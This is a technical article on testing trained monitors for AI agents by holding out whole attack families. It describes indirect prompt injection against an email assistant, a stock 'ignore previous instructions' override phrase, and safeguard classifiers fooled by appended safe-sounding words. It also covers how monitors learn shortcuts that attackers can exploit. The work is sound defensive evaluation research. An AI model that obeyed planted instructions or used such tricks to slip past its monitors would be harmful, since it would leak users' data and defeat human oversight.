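# Leave-one-attack-family-out evaluation of trained monitors for AI agents

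## Trained monitors and the problem of memorised attacks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a mail client, a file store or a web browser, and reading what they return. An agent can delete files, leak data or send money to the wrong account by mistake, so many developers run a monitor beside it, a model or program that reads the record of the agent's work and scores how likely it is to contain misbehaviour. Some monitors are general language models with a written instruction. A trained monitor has weights or a prompt that a developer has fitted to labelled examples of good and bad runs.

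Leave-one-attack-family-out evaluation tests whether a trained monitor has learned to recognise misbehaviour or only the attacks it trained on. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a mechanism, a generator, an author or a setting. The tester trains the monitor without one family, measures how well it catches attacks from that family, and repeats this for every family.

### An agent, its trajectory and its monitor

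Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant calls its mail tool and gets back five messages. One, from a stranger, contains an instruction to find the latest budget file and send it to an outside address. The assistant searches the file store, emails the budget to that address, and then gives the user a summary of the other four messages. In this kind of attack, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text where the model will read it and never talks to the model directly.

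This case is realistic. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. At the hardest level, participants had to make it send a confidential profit forecast to an outsider. They also point to a vulnerability notice that Microsoft issued in 2025 for an email attack of this type. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has since found phishing emails that target both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

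The trajectory of such a run is the whole record in order: the request, each tool call with its arguments, each result, and the messages. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write this down formally. At step $t$ the agent proposes an action $a_t$ and, once the action has run, receives an observation $o_t$. The history $H_t$ is the list of all earlier pairs of action and observation. Their monitor is a function

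$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T)$$

where $u$ is the user's request, $T$ describes the available tools and $y_t$ is the verdict on the proposed action. A monitor of this type can stop the email before it leaves. The detectors in Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, work on finished runs instead. They give the whole trajectory one score and raise an alert when the score reaches a threshold. By then the budget file is gone, but somebody finds out.

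### How a monitor learns

Training starts with trajectories or single steps labelled safe or unsafe. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual method, training a small open model with four billion parameters in two stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers. Zheng and colleagues used about 3,000 of them. Each gives a verdict and a risk category, and for unsafe cases also identifies the unsafe step and explains the danger. A larger model, GPT-5.4, was given the correct labels and wrote the answers, and the team discarded any that contradicted those labels. Training then raises the probability that the small model produces the same answers, word by word.

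Reinforcement learning follows. Now the monitor writes its own answers and a program checks them. In StepGuard a correct verdict earns half a point, and a correct risk category earns another half, but only if the verdict was right. The method that turns these points into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each input the monitor samples several answers, and the algorithm compares each one with the group's average:

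$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward of answer $j$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If the monitor judges the poisoned-email run four times and earns 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages $A_j$ are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and the two average answers contribute nothing. If all four had earned the same reward, the run would have provided no training signal. Because an answer's advantage depends on the other rewards in its group, developers often sample far more answers per input than other methods need, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

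Mou and colleagues use GRPO with a slightly different reward. It starts at 1 and subtracts 1/3 for each wrong answer to three questions: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the action comes from a planted instruction, and whether the tool call is safe. They chose reinforcement learning partly because earlier work had found that it generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

Both rewards compare the monitor's final answers with labels. The monitor also writes out its reasoning, but neither reward depends on whether that reasoning is sound.

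### Where the training attacks come from

Labelled attacks on real agents are scarce. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately playing the attacker (red-teaming), and none reached the highest level. Google searched archived snapshots of the public web, two to three billion pages each, for planted instructions aimed at AI systems. It found pranks, attempts to game search rankings and a small number of attempts at data theft, most of them crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search started from well-known injection phrases, so it will have missed attacks in unfamiliar wording.

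Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) is more alarming. It describes live websites whose hidden text is meant to make AI agents send unauthorised payments, destroy data or approve scam advertisements. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, but its researchers knew of no confirmed case in which the advertisement attack had worked on a deployed system.

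A good training set would contain a few thousand varied, verified hijackings of real agents. Nobody has published one, so developers generate attacks instead. Zheng and colleagues built an attack generator that picks a type of risk and a set of tools, writes a scenario around them, and runs it in a simulated environment. AgentDrift, a benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues examine, contains 12,536 synthetic trajectories, all from one language model. Mou and colleagues trained on 2,193 labelled steps from two existing datasets.

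Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a contest to improve on earlier benchmarks, which they say typically hold 100 to 1,000 attacks built from fixed templates. The contest's 839 participants produced 208,095 distinct prompts, each tagged with the team that wrote it. The prompts vary widely in wording, but they all target the same simulated assistant and try to trigger the same email tool.

### How a shortcut earns full reward

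An example with ten runs of the email assistant, four attacks and six benign, shows why a narrow supply of attacks matters and introduces the usual measures. A monitor scores the attacks 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the benign runs 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The developer sets the alert threshold at 0.5.

- Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor flags: three of four, or 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign runs that it wrongly flags: one of six, or 17%.
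- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores above a random benign run, with ties counting half. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, and the attack scores higher in 23 of them, so the AUROC is 0.96. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here three of four. Unlike the other measures, it depends on how common attacks are. With the same recall and false-positive rate but only one attack per hundred runs, precision would fall to about 4%.

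Suppose that all four attacks came from one generator, which opens every injection with "ignore previous instructions", and that no benign email contains those words. A monitor that only searches for the phrase would score every attack 1 and every benign run 0, giving it 100% recall, a false-positive rate of zero and an AUROC of 1. During reinforcement learning, a verdict based on the phrase earns the same reward as one based on tracing the outgoing budget file back to a stranger's request, and the phrase is much easier to find. The phrase is a shortcut, meaning a feature that separates attacks from benign runs in the dataset but does not define misbehaviour.

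Developers commonly use a pooled split, which divides the data at random into training and test sets so that every attack family appears in both. The test attacks then also contain the phrase, and the monitor that searches for it gets a perfect score, so more data of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

The next version of the example replaces the four attacks with four in the style of an entry that succeeded in the contest by Abdelnabi and colleagues. "Nate" writes that the boss is yelling, asks for a confirmation to go out right away, and offers pizza and beer in thanks. The email doesn't mention previous instructions. The phrase-searching monitor now scores all ten runs 0, so its recall is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. It would also raise false alarms, for example when an assistant summarised an article about prompt injection that quoted such phrases. When Google searched the web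 for injection phrases, most of the matches were harmless, and many were in research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

Real monitors usually fall between understanding and phrase-matching, and two further measures describe where a monitor falls. For example, an untrained model might have an AUROC of 0.70 on the friendly emails. Training raises this to 0.96 if such emails are in the training data, and to 0.75 if they are the held-out family, which the developer does not use for training or for any choice made before the test. The generalisation gap is 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21. The share of training gain kept is (0.75 − 0.70) / (0.96 − 0.70), or about a fifth.

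Attacks share fixed phrases in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which planted text is meant to divert agents from office and travel tasks. Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed attack strings occur in 99.6% of its compromised trajectories and in none of the benign ones. A rule that only checks for those strings, with no training, has an AUROC of 0.998. But the strings also occur in 94.7% of the trajectories in which the attack failed, so a monitor that relies on them detects that somebody planted text, not that the agent obeyed it.

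In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training trajectories and in under 5% of the attacked ones, apparently because the generator used a different template for each category. Deleting the digits changes the AUROC of a word-based classifier by at most 0.001, because dozens of other template words also distinguish benign trajectories from attacked ones.

Designers can block the shortcuts they think of. For every unsafe trajectory, Zheng and colleagues generate two safe ones that share its opening but diverge at the risky step, plus a benign one that uses the same tools. This prevents a monitor from passing by treating a particular tool as a sign of danger. But all four trajectories come from one generator, so the monitor can still exploit any pattern in the generator's output that nobody noticed.

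### Older forms of the problem

Machine-learning researchers faced this problem long before they began monitoring AI agents. When data come in groups, such as patients, hospitals or speakers, a random split puts records from the same group in both the training and test sets. The basic remedy, leave-one-group-out validation, holds out a whole group at a time, so the score reflects performance on a group that was not in the training data.

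A pneumonia classifier described in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates what can go wrong without testing on held-out groups. It worked well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

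In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a related criticism of systems that look for intruders in network traffic. Much of machine learning makes a closed-world assumption, roughly that the training examples cover the kinds of thing the system will meet later. Intruders can break this assumption by using new kinds of attack. Sommer and Paxson argued that learning methods are much better at finding more of what they have already seen than at finding something new, but the appeal of these detectors was that they would catch new attacks. Trained agent monitors are meant to do much the same.

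Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the general problem with a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when position no longer predicted the answer. When the test data come from the same source as the training data, the test score can't show which of the three rules the network learned.

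They also warn that larger datasets do not eliminate shortcuts, because a systematic bias in how people collect data remains however much they collect. They recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data but still have a clear right answer. Holding out an attack family is one way to do that.

### Keywords in safeguard models

Language models that screen for safety also learn shortcuts. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, studied safeguard models, which decide whether a user's prompt to a chatbot is harmful. Developers often train these models on synthetic prompts, which have recurring patterns in their wording. In the training data of one such model, WildGuard, safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones commands. The five tokens most strongly tied to the "safe" label are the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and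 "can".

The team then tried to exploit this by appending safe-associated words, in no sensible order, to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard, another safeguard model, accepted as many as 135 of them, compared with the roughly 40 implied by its ordinary recall on that benchmark. The number WildGuard accepted rose from roughly 5 to 20. The requests were as harmful as before, so the added words are the most likely cause of the extra misses. In a companion test, strings of random harmful-associated words were rejected more often as they grew longer. This is weaker evidence, because it is not clear whether a safeguard model should reject a string of alarming words.

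Results on ordinary benchmarks suggest the same thing, but less clearly. WildGuard's precision is 98.4% on XSTest, whose safe prompts have keywords similar to those in WildGuard's training data, and 39.9% on ORBench, whose safe prompts do not. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in their mix of safe and harmful prompts, and both affect precision.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys its meaning but keeps its keywords, and subtracted a weighted share of the model's output on the shuffled version from its output on the original. With the correction for harmful-associated words at full strength, WildGuard's average precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but its recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3% because some of its correct verdicts had also depended on the keywords. The experiments cover only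 single prompts. An agent's trajectory adds tool names, arguments and pages of tool output, any of which can carry similar cues.

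## How to build the held-out test

Holding out an attack family removes any cues peculiar to that family from the training data, so the tester doesn't have to guess which shortcuts the monitor uses. Most of the work is making sure that none of the family's attacks remain in that data.

### The procedure

The tester first labels every attack with its family and every benign run with its source, such as the task, the tool server or the agent model behind it. Then, for each family in turn:

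1. Take the family's attacks out of the training data, together with benign runs from the same sources.
2. Take them out of the validation data too, and out of any worked examples in the monitor's prompt.
3. Train the monitor on what is left, and use only what is left to choose its settings and its checkpoint (the saved version of the model that the developer keeps).
4. Set the alert threshold on the same remaining data and freeze it.
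5. Score the family's attacks and the matching benign runs, and record the recall, the false-positive rate and the AUROC.
6. Discard that monitor, put the family back and move on to the next one.

In symbols, let $A_k$ be the attacks in family $k$ and $B_k$ the benign runs that go with them. Let $f_{-k}$ be the monitor trained without either, and $\theta_{-k}$ its threshold. The held-out score is

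$$s_k = M(f_{-k}, \theta_{-k};\; A_k \cup B_k)$$

where $M$ is the chosen measure. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gives nearly the same definition for classifiers of malicious prompts, with whole public datasets as the groups.

The test requires a separate monitor for each held-out family, so seven families mean seven training runs. Fomin's classifiers are logistic regressions on a language model's internal activations, and each one trains in minutes. Fine-tuning a large monitor seven times takes much more compute.

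### Choosing settings and thresholds blind

A developer might save the monitor after each of ten passes through the training data and keep the version that scores best on the held-out family. The monitor was never trained on that family's attacks, but the developer used them to choose among the ten versions, so the winning score is partly luck.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, examined this problem for image classifiers that have to work on new kinds of picture, such as sketches after training on photographs. They argue that a training method is incomplete until its designer specifies how to choose the settings. They compare three ways of choosing:

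- Set aside part of every training group and keep the version that does best on the pooled remainder. This assumes that the test group resembles the training groups.
- Run a smaller leave-one-out test among the training groups, keep the settings with the best average, and retrain on all of them. This assumes that training and test groups come from a common pool.
- Choose on the test group. They call this oracle selection, do not accept it as valid benchmarking, and want anyone who uses it to disclose it. In their own oracle runs they allowed 20 looks at the test group and no early stopping.

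The inner leave-one-out test is expensive. With seven families and 20 candidate settings, the tester has to train without each possible pair of families. There are 21 pairs, which makes 420 training runs, plus seven final ones. (A monitor trained without families A and B serves twice, to choose settings for the test on A and for the test on B.)

Validating on an attack family left out of training may not be worth the extra work. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data, reports that validation on unfamiliar groups chose models at least as good as those chosen by validation on familiar ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite. One suggested reason is that their datasets contain a few very different groups, while most of those in *WILDS* contain many. Attack families are also usually few and very different, so validating on pooled data from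 the training families may be good enough for monitors.

The threshold also needs to be set without using the held-out family. Abbasi and colleagues set theirs at the 20th percentile of the training attacks' scores, which flags 80% of those attacks. Even on an ordinary split, one of their detectors then caught only 68% of the test attacks. The reported result should include that shortfall, since a deployed monitor would have it too. Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely between held-out datasets, so a tester who picks the best threshold for each family after the test will report a recall that no deployed monitor could have reached.

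Some developers put labelled examples in a monitor's prompt instead of training it. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models with frozen weights this way in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. The examples serve the same purpose as training data, so the team excluded the test family from them.

Other monitors have several trained parts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. A text classifier, fine-tuned on a range of known leakage attempts, screens each query. A second classifier then checks a graph of related queries for suspicious patterns. The paper's leave-one-attack-family-out test excludes each family in turn from the training and validation graphs. The tester of such a system also has to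 refit the text classifier without the held-out family each time, because the classifier's original training data may include that family.

### Choosing the families

The same attacks can be grouped into quite different families. This table lists ten invented attacks, each with a mechanism (the trick it uses), a generator, an author, an environment in which the agent works, and a tool the attacker wants the agent to misuse.

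| Attack | Mechanism | Generator | Author | Environment | Tool misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Override command | Template | Ana | Office | Send email |
| 2 | Override command | Template | Ana | Banking | Send money |
| 3 | Override command | Language model | Ben | Office | Delete file |
| 4 | Override command | By hand | Chen | Coding | Run command |
| 5 | Impersonation | Language model | Ben | Office | Send email |
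| 6 | Impersonation | Language model | Ana | Banking | Send money |
| 7 | Impersonation | By hand | Ben | Office | Send email |
| 8 | Altered tool description | Template | Ben | Coding | Run command |
| 9 | Altered tool description | Language model | Ana | Coding | Send email |
| 10 | Altered tool description | By hand | Chen | Banking | Send money |

Each column gives a different set of families, and holding them out simulates a different change after deployment.

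| Grouping | Families | Question for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 1–4; 5–7; 8–10 | Will the monitor catch a new kind of trick? |
| Generator | 1, 2, 8; 3, 5, 6, 9; 4, 7, 10 | Did it learn the habits of one program or model? |
| Author | 1, 2, 6, 9; 3, 5, 7, 8; 4, 10 | Will it catch attacks by people whose work it has not seen? |
| Environment | 1, 3, 5, 7; 2, 6, 10; 4, 8, 9 | Will it work when the agent gets a new kind of job? |
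| Tool misused | 1, 5, 7, 9; 2, 6, 10; 4, 8; 3 | Will it work when the agent gets new tools? |

Attacks 1 and 2 come from the same author and the same template. If the tester holds out the office environment, attack 1 goes into the test and attack 2 stays in training. A monitor that only searches for the template's opening phrase will catch attack 1, and the tester will conclude that the monitor works in a new environment, which is true only as long as attackers keep using that template.

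Two ways of grouping attacks can also coincide. If all the banking attacks misuse the payment tool and no other attacks do, a poor score on them could come from the unfamiliar setting or from the unfamiliar tool. AgentDrift has this problem in all five of its domains. They share no tools, so Abbasi and colleagues could not hold out a domain without also holding out every tool in it.

A stricter tester can hold out two properties at once. To make attacks 1 and 2 new in both mechanism and generator, the tester removes from training every attack that shares either property with them, which also excludes 3, 4 and 8. That leaves only five of the ten attacks for training, so small datasets run out quickly.

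King and colleagues group their attacks by what the agent's machine does, such as running a shell command or reading a credentials file. The attacks arrive by six kinds of route, including poisoned files, poisoned web pages and tampered tool servers. Tampered servers deliver attacks in all seven held-out families. A good score therefore means that the monitor recognises an unfamiliar action, but often one that arrives by a route it saw in training. To test the monitor on a new route, an evaluator would need to regroup the sessions by route.

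Fomin measured how much the grouping matters by scoring the same data in two ways, first holding out one dataset at a time and then a whole category of attack. For plainly harmful requests, which come from two datasets, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset held out to 44.6% with both held out, because the two are similar enough that training on one helped the classifier with the other. For jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules) and indirect injections, the wider hold-out lowered accuracy by a point or less. On the emails from the LLMail-Inject contest, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also held out.

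Fomin also points out that TaskTracker, an earlier detector of injected instructions, was tested on held-out attack types from the same datasets as its training data. Such a test includes new types of attack but keeps the formatting and style of the training datasets.

Developers should choose what to hold out based on what they expect to change. A company about to connect its assistant to a payment system should hold out tools. A company that wrote all its training attacks with a single language model has more reason to test on attacks written by a different model.

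### Leaks between families

Removing a family by its label is enough only if the label covers everything that makes its attacks alike. Often it doesn't.

Copies are the simplest leak. If one attack collection borrows from another, the same injection can appear in both under different family names. Testers look for copies by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checking the pairs that lie closest together. Fomin's check found 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign prompts. When a prompt sits in two datasets, holding out either one leaves a copy in training, so holding out whole datasets does not eliminate this leak, contrary to what Fomin writes. These duplicates make the held-out false-positive rate look too low, but they should not affect recall, since none of them are attacks.

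Shared templates are harder to find than duplicates, because the texts need not be identical. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found an example in Rotated MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits grouped by angle of rotation. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle, so a model tested on a new angle has already trained on those digits. They regarded this as leaking test data and gave each angle its own digits. An attack dataset has the same flaw if its designer puts the same 50 malicious goals inside each of five wrappers and calls the wrappers families. The tester then has to hold out some of the goals along with the wrapper. In a similar case, Fomin merged two collections of password-extraction attacks, Gandalf and Mosscap, because both use the same system prompt.

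Some overlaps are harmless. Each AgentDrift trajectory has a setting, which includes a simulated user with a company, contacts and a date, and 99.3% of the test trajectories reuse a setting from training. When Abbasi and colleagues split the data again so that training and test shared no settings, they found no measurable drop in AUROC in any of 25 comparisons.

Benign runs need as much care as attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained detectors on a dataset whose 605 benign sessions come from eight language models, while its 3,797 attacked sessions all come from one, glm-4-flash. Suppose that glm-4-flash also produced an eighth of the benign sessions. A classifier that recognised only that model's style would flag every attack and 12.5% of the benign sessions, for an AUROC of about 0.94. Zavrak held out whole tasks, which removes cues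 tied to particular tasks, but the difference in models would remain across tasks, so this split cannot settle whether the detectors used it.

The remedy is to match the benign runs to the attacks. King and colleagues, for example, hold out benign sessions from the same tool servers and other hosts as the held-out attacks. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026), which studies a monitor for agents that operate phone apps, goes further. It pairs each unsafe test trajectory with a benign one that performs the same operations after the user has authorised them. As with the paired trajectories in StepGuard, the monitor then can't use the choice of tool to tell the two apart.

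Nayan and colleagues split their benign prompts at random, so the benign prompts in their held-out tests were of familiar kinds. Those tests produced no false positives, but the false-positive rate was 3.4% in a separate experiment that mixed attacks with varied real conversations from the WildChat collection.

A single language model may also write all the supposedly separate families. Zhang and colleagues reserve nine of their 32 apps for the test set, but the same automated pipeline proposes attacks for training and test apps, and it distils the results of earlier attempts into strategies for later ones. The test therefore shows how the monitor handles new apps, but gives little evidence about how it handles new attackers. A tester can check whether sources leave recognisable traces by training a classifier to identify the source of each example. Fomin's classifier identified the correct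 dataset 96.6% of the time. High accuracy shows that such traces exist, but doesn't prove that a monitor exploits them. The safest check is to include at least one family written by a different person or model.

Labels can also cause problems because benchmark designers define a successful attack differently. Some injections in AgentDojo aim only to stop the agent from finishing the user's task. AgentDojo labels a run with such an injection compromised whenever the task is incomplete, even if the agent would have failed without the injection. Runs with these injections make up 101 of the 2,294 compromised traces that Abbasi and colleagues used.

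King and colleagues measured how much such definitions affect scores. They normally count a session as an attack only if an automatic check finds evidence that the attack took effect. AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.18 when they also counted sessions where the attack left no such evidence or the agent never used the tampered tool. If two families followed different labelling rules, evaluators could easily mistake a drop of that size for a failure to generalise. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by building simulated apps that record the effect of every action. They keep a trajectory as unsafe only if the harmful effect occurred, although a verifier still has to judge whether the user had authorised it.

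Holding out an attack family doesn't remove it from the monitor's pretraining data, which may include public benchmarks. Familiarity can also be subtler than memorised examples. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta that asks a general language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. They ran it on Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Llama did better on AgentDrift, which a version of Llama 3.3 70B had written, with an AUROC of 0.856 against 0.817. It did not do better on AgentDojo, where it scored 0.930 against 0.934. The two models also differ in ability, so this is only a hint that models find their own family's writing easier to judge. The team also notes that Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind.

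Attacks written after the base model's training cutoff avoid the problem of memorised examples. If none are available, the tester can at least score the base model before monitor training to see how well it already detects the held-out attacks.

### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of new attacks from the families it trained on and 60% of attacks from the held-out family. The 35-point drop may reflect harder attacks in the held-out family as well as a failure to generalise. If a monitor that did train on that family catches only 70% of the same attacks, then 25 of the 35 points come from difficulty and 10 from not having trained on the family.

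*WILDS* illustrates this with the task of finding wheat heads in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to pick out, so a model might do worse on the North American images even if it had trained on similar ones. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, the tester keeps the test images fixed and trains a second model on a mixture that includes some North American data. In *WILDS*, that second model reached 63.3% accuracy and the model trained only on European images reached 49.6%, so unfamiliarity accounts for a drop of 13.7 points.

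The comparison can also show that unfamiliarity is not the cause of poor performance. *WILDS* describes an experiment with New York police records of pedestrians stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Models that predicted whether a weapon was present did much worse for some racial groups and locations, and training specifically on those groups and locations did not reduce the disparities. The more likely reason is that the records were noisier for those groups, possibly because of biased policing.

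A fair comparison between a monitor that has trained on an attack family and one that hasn't needs the same test items and equally large training sets. With five families of 400 attacks each, for example, the tester sets aside 200 attacks from the family under test and trains neither monitor on them. One monitor trains on all 1,600 attacks from the other four families. The other trains on the remaining 200 from the family under test and 350 from each of the other four, which also makes 1,600. Both use the same benign training runs, and both score the same 200 held-out attacks and the same matched benign runs. If the second monitor trained on the 200 attacks in addition to all 1,600 from the other families, part of its advantage might come from having more examples.

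This design can slightly underestimate how much performance drops on an unfamiliar attack family, because a model trained on several families may do slightly worse on one of them than a model trained on that family alone.

### The gap and the share of training gain kept

A third score completes the comparison, that of the base model with no monitor training, on the same test items. For family $k$, write $s_k^{\text{in}}$ for the score with the family included in training, $s_k^{\text{out}}$ for the score with it held out, and $s_k^{0}$ for the untrained score. In these symbols, the two measures from the example of the friendly emails are

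$$\text{generalisation gap}_k = s_k^{\text{in}} - s_k^{\text{out}}$$

$$\text{share of training gain kept}_k = \frac{s_k^{\text{out}} - s_k^{0}}{s_k^{\text{in}} - s_k^{0}}$$

Suppose recall on an attack family is 0.92 when the family is included in training, 0.60 when it is held out, and 0.55 with no training. The gap is 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32. Training with the family included adds 0.37 to the untrained recall, and training on only the other families adds 0.05, so the share of training gain kept is 0.05 / 0.37, or about 14%. The base model could already catch most of the attacks behind the 0.60, so a developer who saw only that figure might overestimate how well the monitor's training generalizes.

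The untrained score can change the verdict completely, even when the gap stays at 0.32:

| Included | Held out | Untrained | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 14% |
| 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 61% |
| 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.32 | −19% |

If the monitor's recall on the new family was 0.10 before training, most of what it learned from the other families carries over, but if that recall was 0.65, training on the other families made the monitor worse at catching the new one.

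The share becomes useless when training adds little even with the family included. If recall rises only from 0.55 to 0.57, the denominator is 0.02, and a few test attacks can move the share to almost any value. The three raw scores should always appear beside the share. Even in the main example, the gain of 0.05 is only ten attacks out of 200, which is weak evidence without an uncertainty interval.

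Recall should also be reported with the false-positive rate, because a monitor can catch many violations by blocking far too much. Zhang and colleagues report that their untrained model, given only a prompt, intercepted 64.5% of violations but stepped in too early 58.6% of the time. After training, it intercepted 76.2% and stepped in too early 5.2% of the time. To compare monitors fairly, the tester can use AUROC, or set each monitor's threshold for the same false-positive rate on the remaining data and then report its actual false-positive rate on the test.

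Published evaluations seldom include all three scores on the same items. Zhang and colleagues report the untrained score, but their main comparison has no equally large monitor trained on the nine held-out apps, so the gap is unknown. Zavrak compares a random split with a split by task, using the same model and training procedure, but the two splits put different sessions in the test set. Fomin's overall comparison uses the same collection of prompts for the familiar and held-out scores, but the dataset-by-dataset figures use a different sample for each.

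Nayan and colleagues report only the held-out scores, with recall between 99.9% and 100% for all four families. Recall on families seen in training could therefore be at most 0.1 percentage points higher. They don't measure how easy the task was. Their graph classifier has no pretrained base model to compare against, but a simple rule that flags any long run of similar queries could serve as a baseline. If that rule also scored near 100%, we would learn little from the held-out test about what training had added.

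## What a few held-out families can establish

Suppose a tester holds out seven attack families in turn, each with 200 attacks, and the monitor's recall on them is 0.91, 0.86, 0.84, 0.80, 0.76, 0.64 and 0.58. The mean is 0.77. The developer wants to know how the monitor will do on an eighth family that nobody has collected yet. The mean estimates this, but it depends on an assumption about where attack families come from, and it is much less certain than a test on 1,400 attacks would suggest.

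### What the mean estimates

Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, worked out what a leave-one-source-out average estimates. In their model, each source of data (here, each attack family) comes independently from one unknown distribution of sources, and the individual examples then come from within the source. Call the distribution of families $\Pi$, and let $\bar{s}$ be the mean of the held-out scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$. Then

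$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{s}] = \mathbb{E}\left[M(f_{F_1,\dots,F_{K-1}};\; F_K)\right], \qquad F_1,\dots,F_K \sim \Pi$$

where $f_{F_1,\dots,F_{K-1}}$ is a monitor trained on $K-1$ families and $F_K$ is a new family from the same distribution. The developer will normally deploy a monitor trained on all $K$ families, which should do a little better, so the estimate is slightly pessimistic.

Even with more attacks, the score from a pooled split doesn't estimate performance on new families. Geras and Sutton checked this with a classifier that labels Amazon reviews as positive or negative, treating each product category as a source. As the number of reviews grew, the error estimate from holding out whole categories converged on the true error for a new category, while the estimate from random splitting converged on a figure that was too optimistic.

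Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, ran a similar check on 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They trained four kinds of classifier on four sources, estimated the AUROC from those four alone, and compared the estimate with the actual AUROC on the fifth. Random splits overestimated it by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the classifier. Holding out whole sources reduced the average error to between −0.03 and 0.004. But for one of the neural networks, the errors averaged almost zero with a standard deviation of 0.14. Most developers run only one evaluation, which can be far off even though the method is about right on average.

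All this assumes that the new family comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Some of the arguments below need only a weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the families is equally likely. Attack collections can easily violate this. If attackers wrote the newer families to get past monitors that caught the older ones, the next family will probably be harder to catch than a typical old one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every method for generalising to new domains relies on some untestable assumption of this kind.

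The average score across held-out families also depends on how they are weighted. Afendras and Markatou (2016), in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, object that real sources differ in size, and they weight each source by its share of the data. For attack families, equal weights estimate performance on a family picked at random, while weights by size estimate performance on an attack picked at random from the dataset. Equal weights are usually the better default because family sizes often reflect how easy each kind of attack was to generate.

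### Why more attacks barely help

The seven scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, so the standard error of their mean is $0.12/\sqrt{7} = 0.045$. With so few values, a 95% interval uses the t distribution with six degrees of freedom, whose multiplier is 2.45 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is 0.77 ± 0.11, or 0.66 to 0.88.

A tester who treated the 1,400 attacks as independent would get ±0.02. That interval describes recall on further attacks from the same seven families.

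The uncertainty has two parts. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true scores between families, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single attack's result within a family, and $n$ the number of attacks per family, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) \approx \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}$$

Adding attacks within each family shrinks only the second term. In the example, 200 attacks per family bring the noise in each score down to about 0.03, so most of the 0.12 spread in scores is real difference between families. Increasing the number of attacks per family from 200 to 20,000 would lower the standard error only from 0.045 to 0.044. With 28 families instead of seven, and still 200 attacks each, it would fall to 0.023, but this would require 28 training runs.

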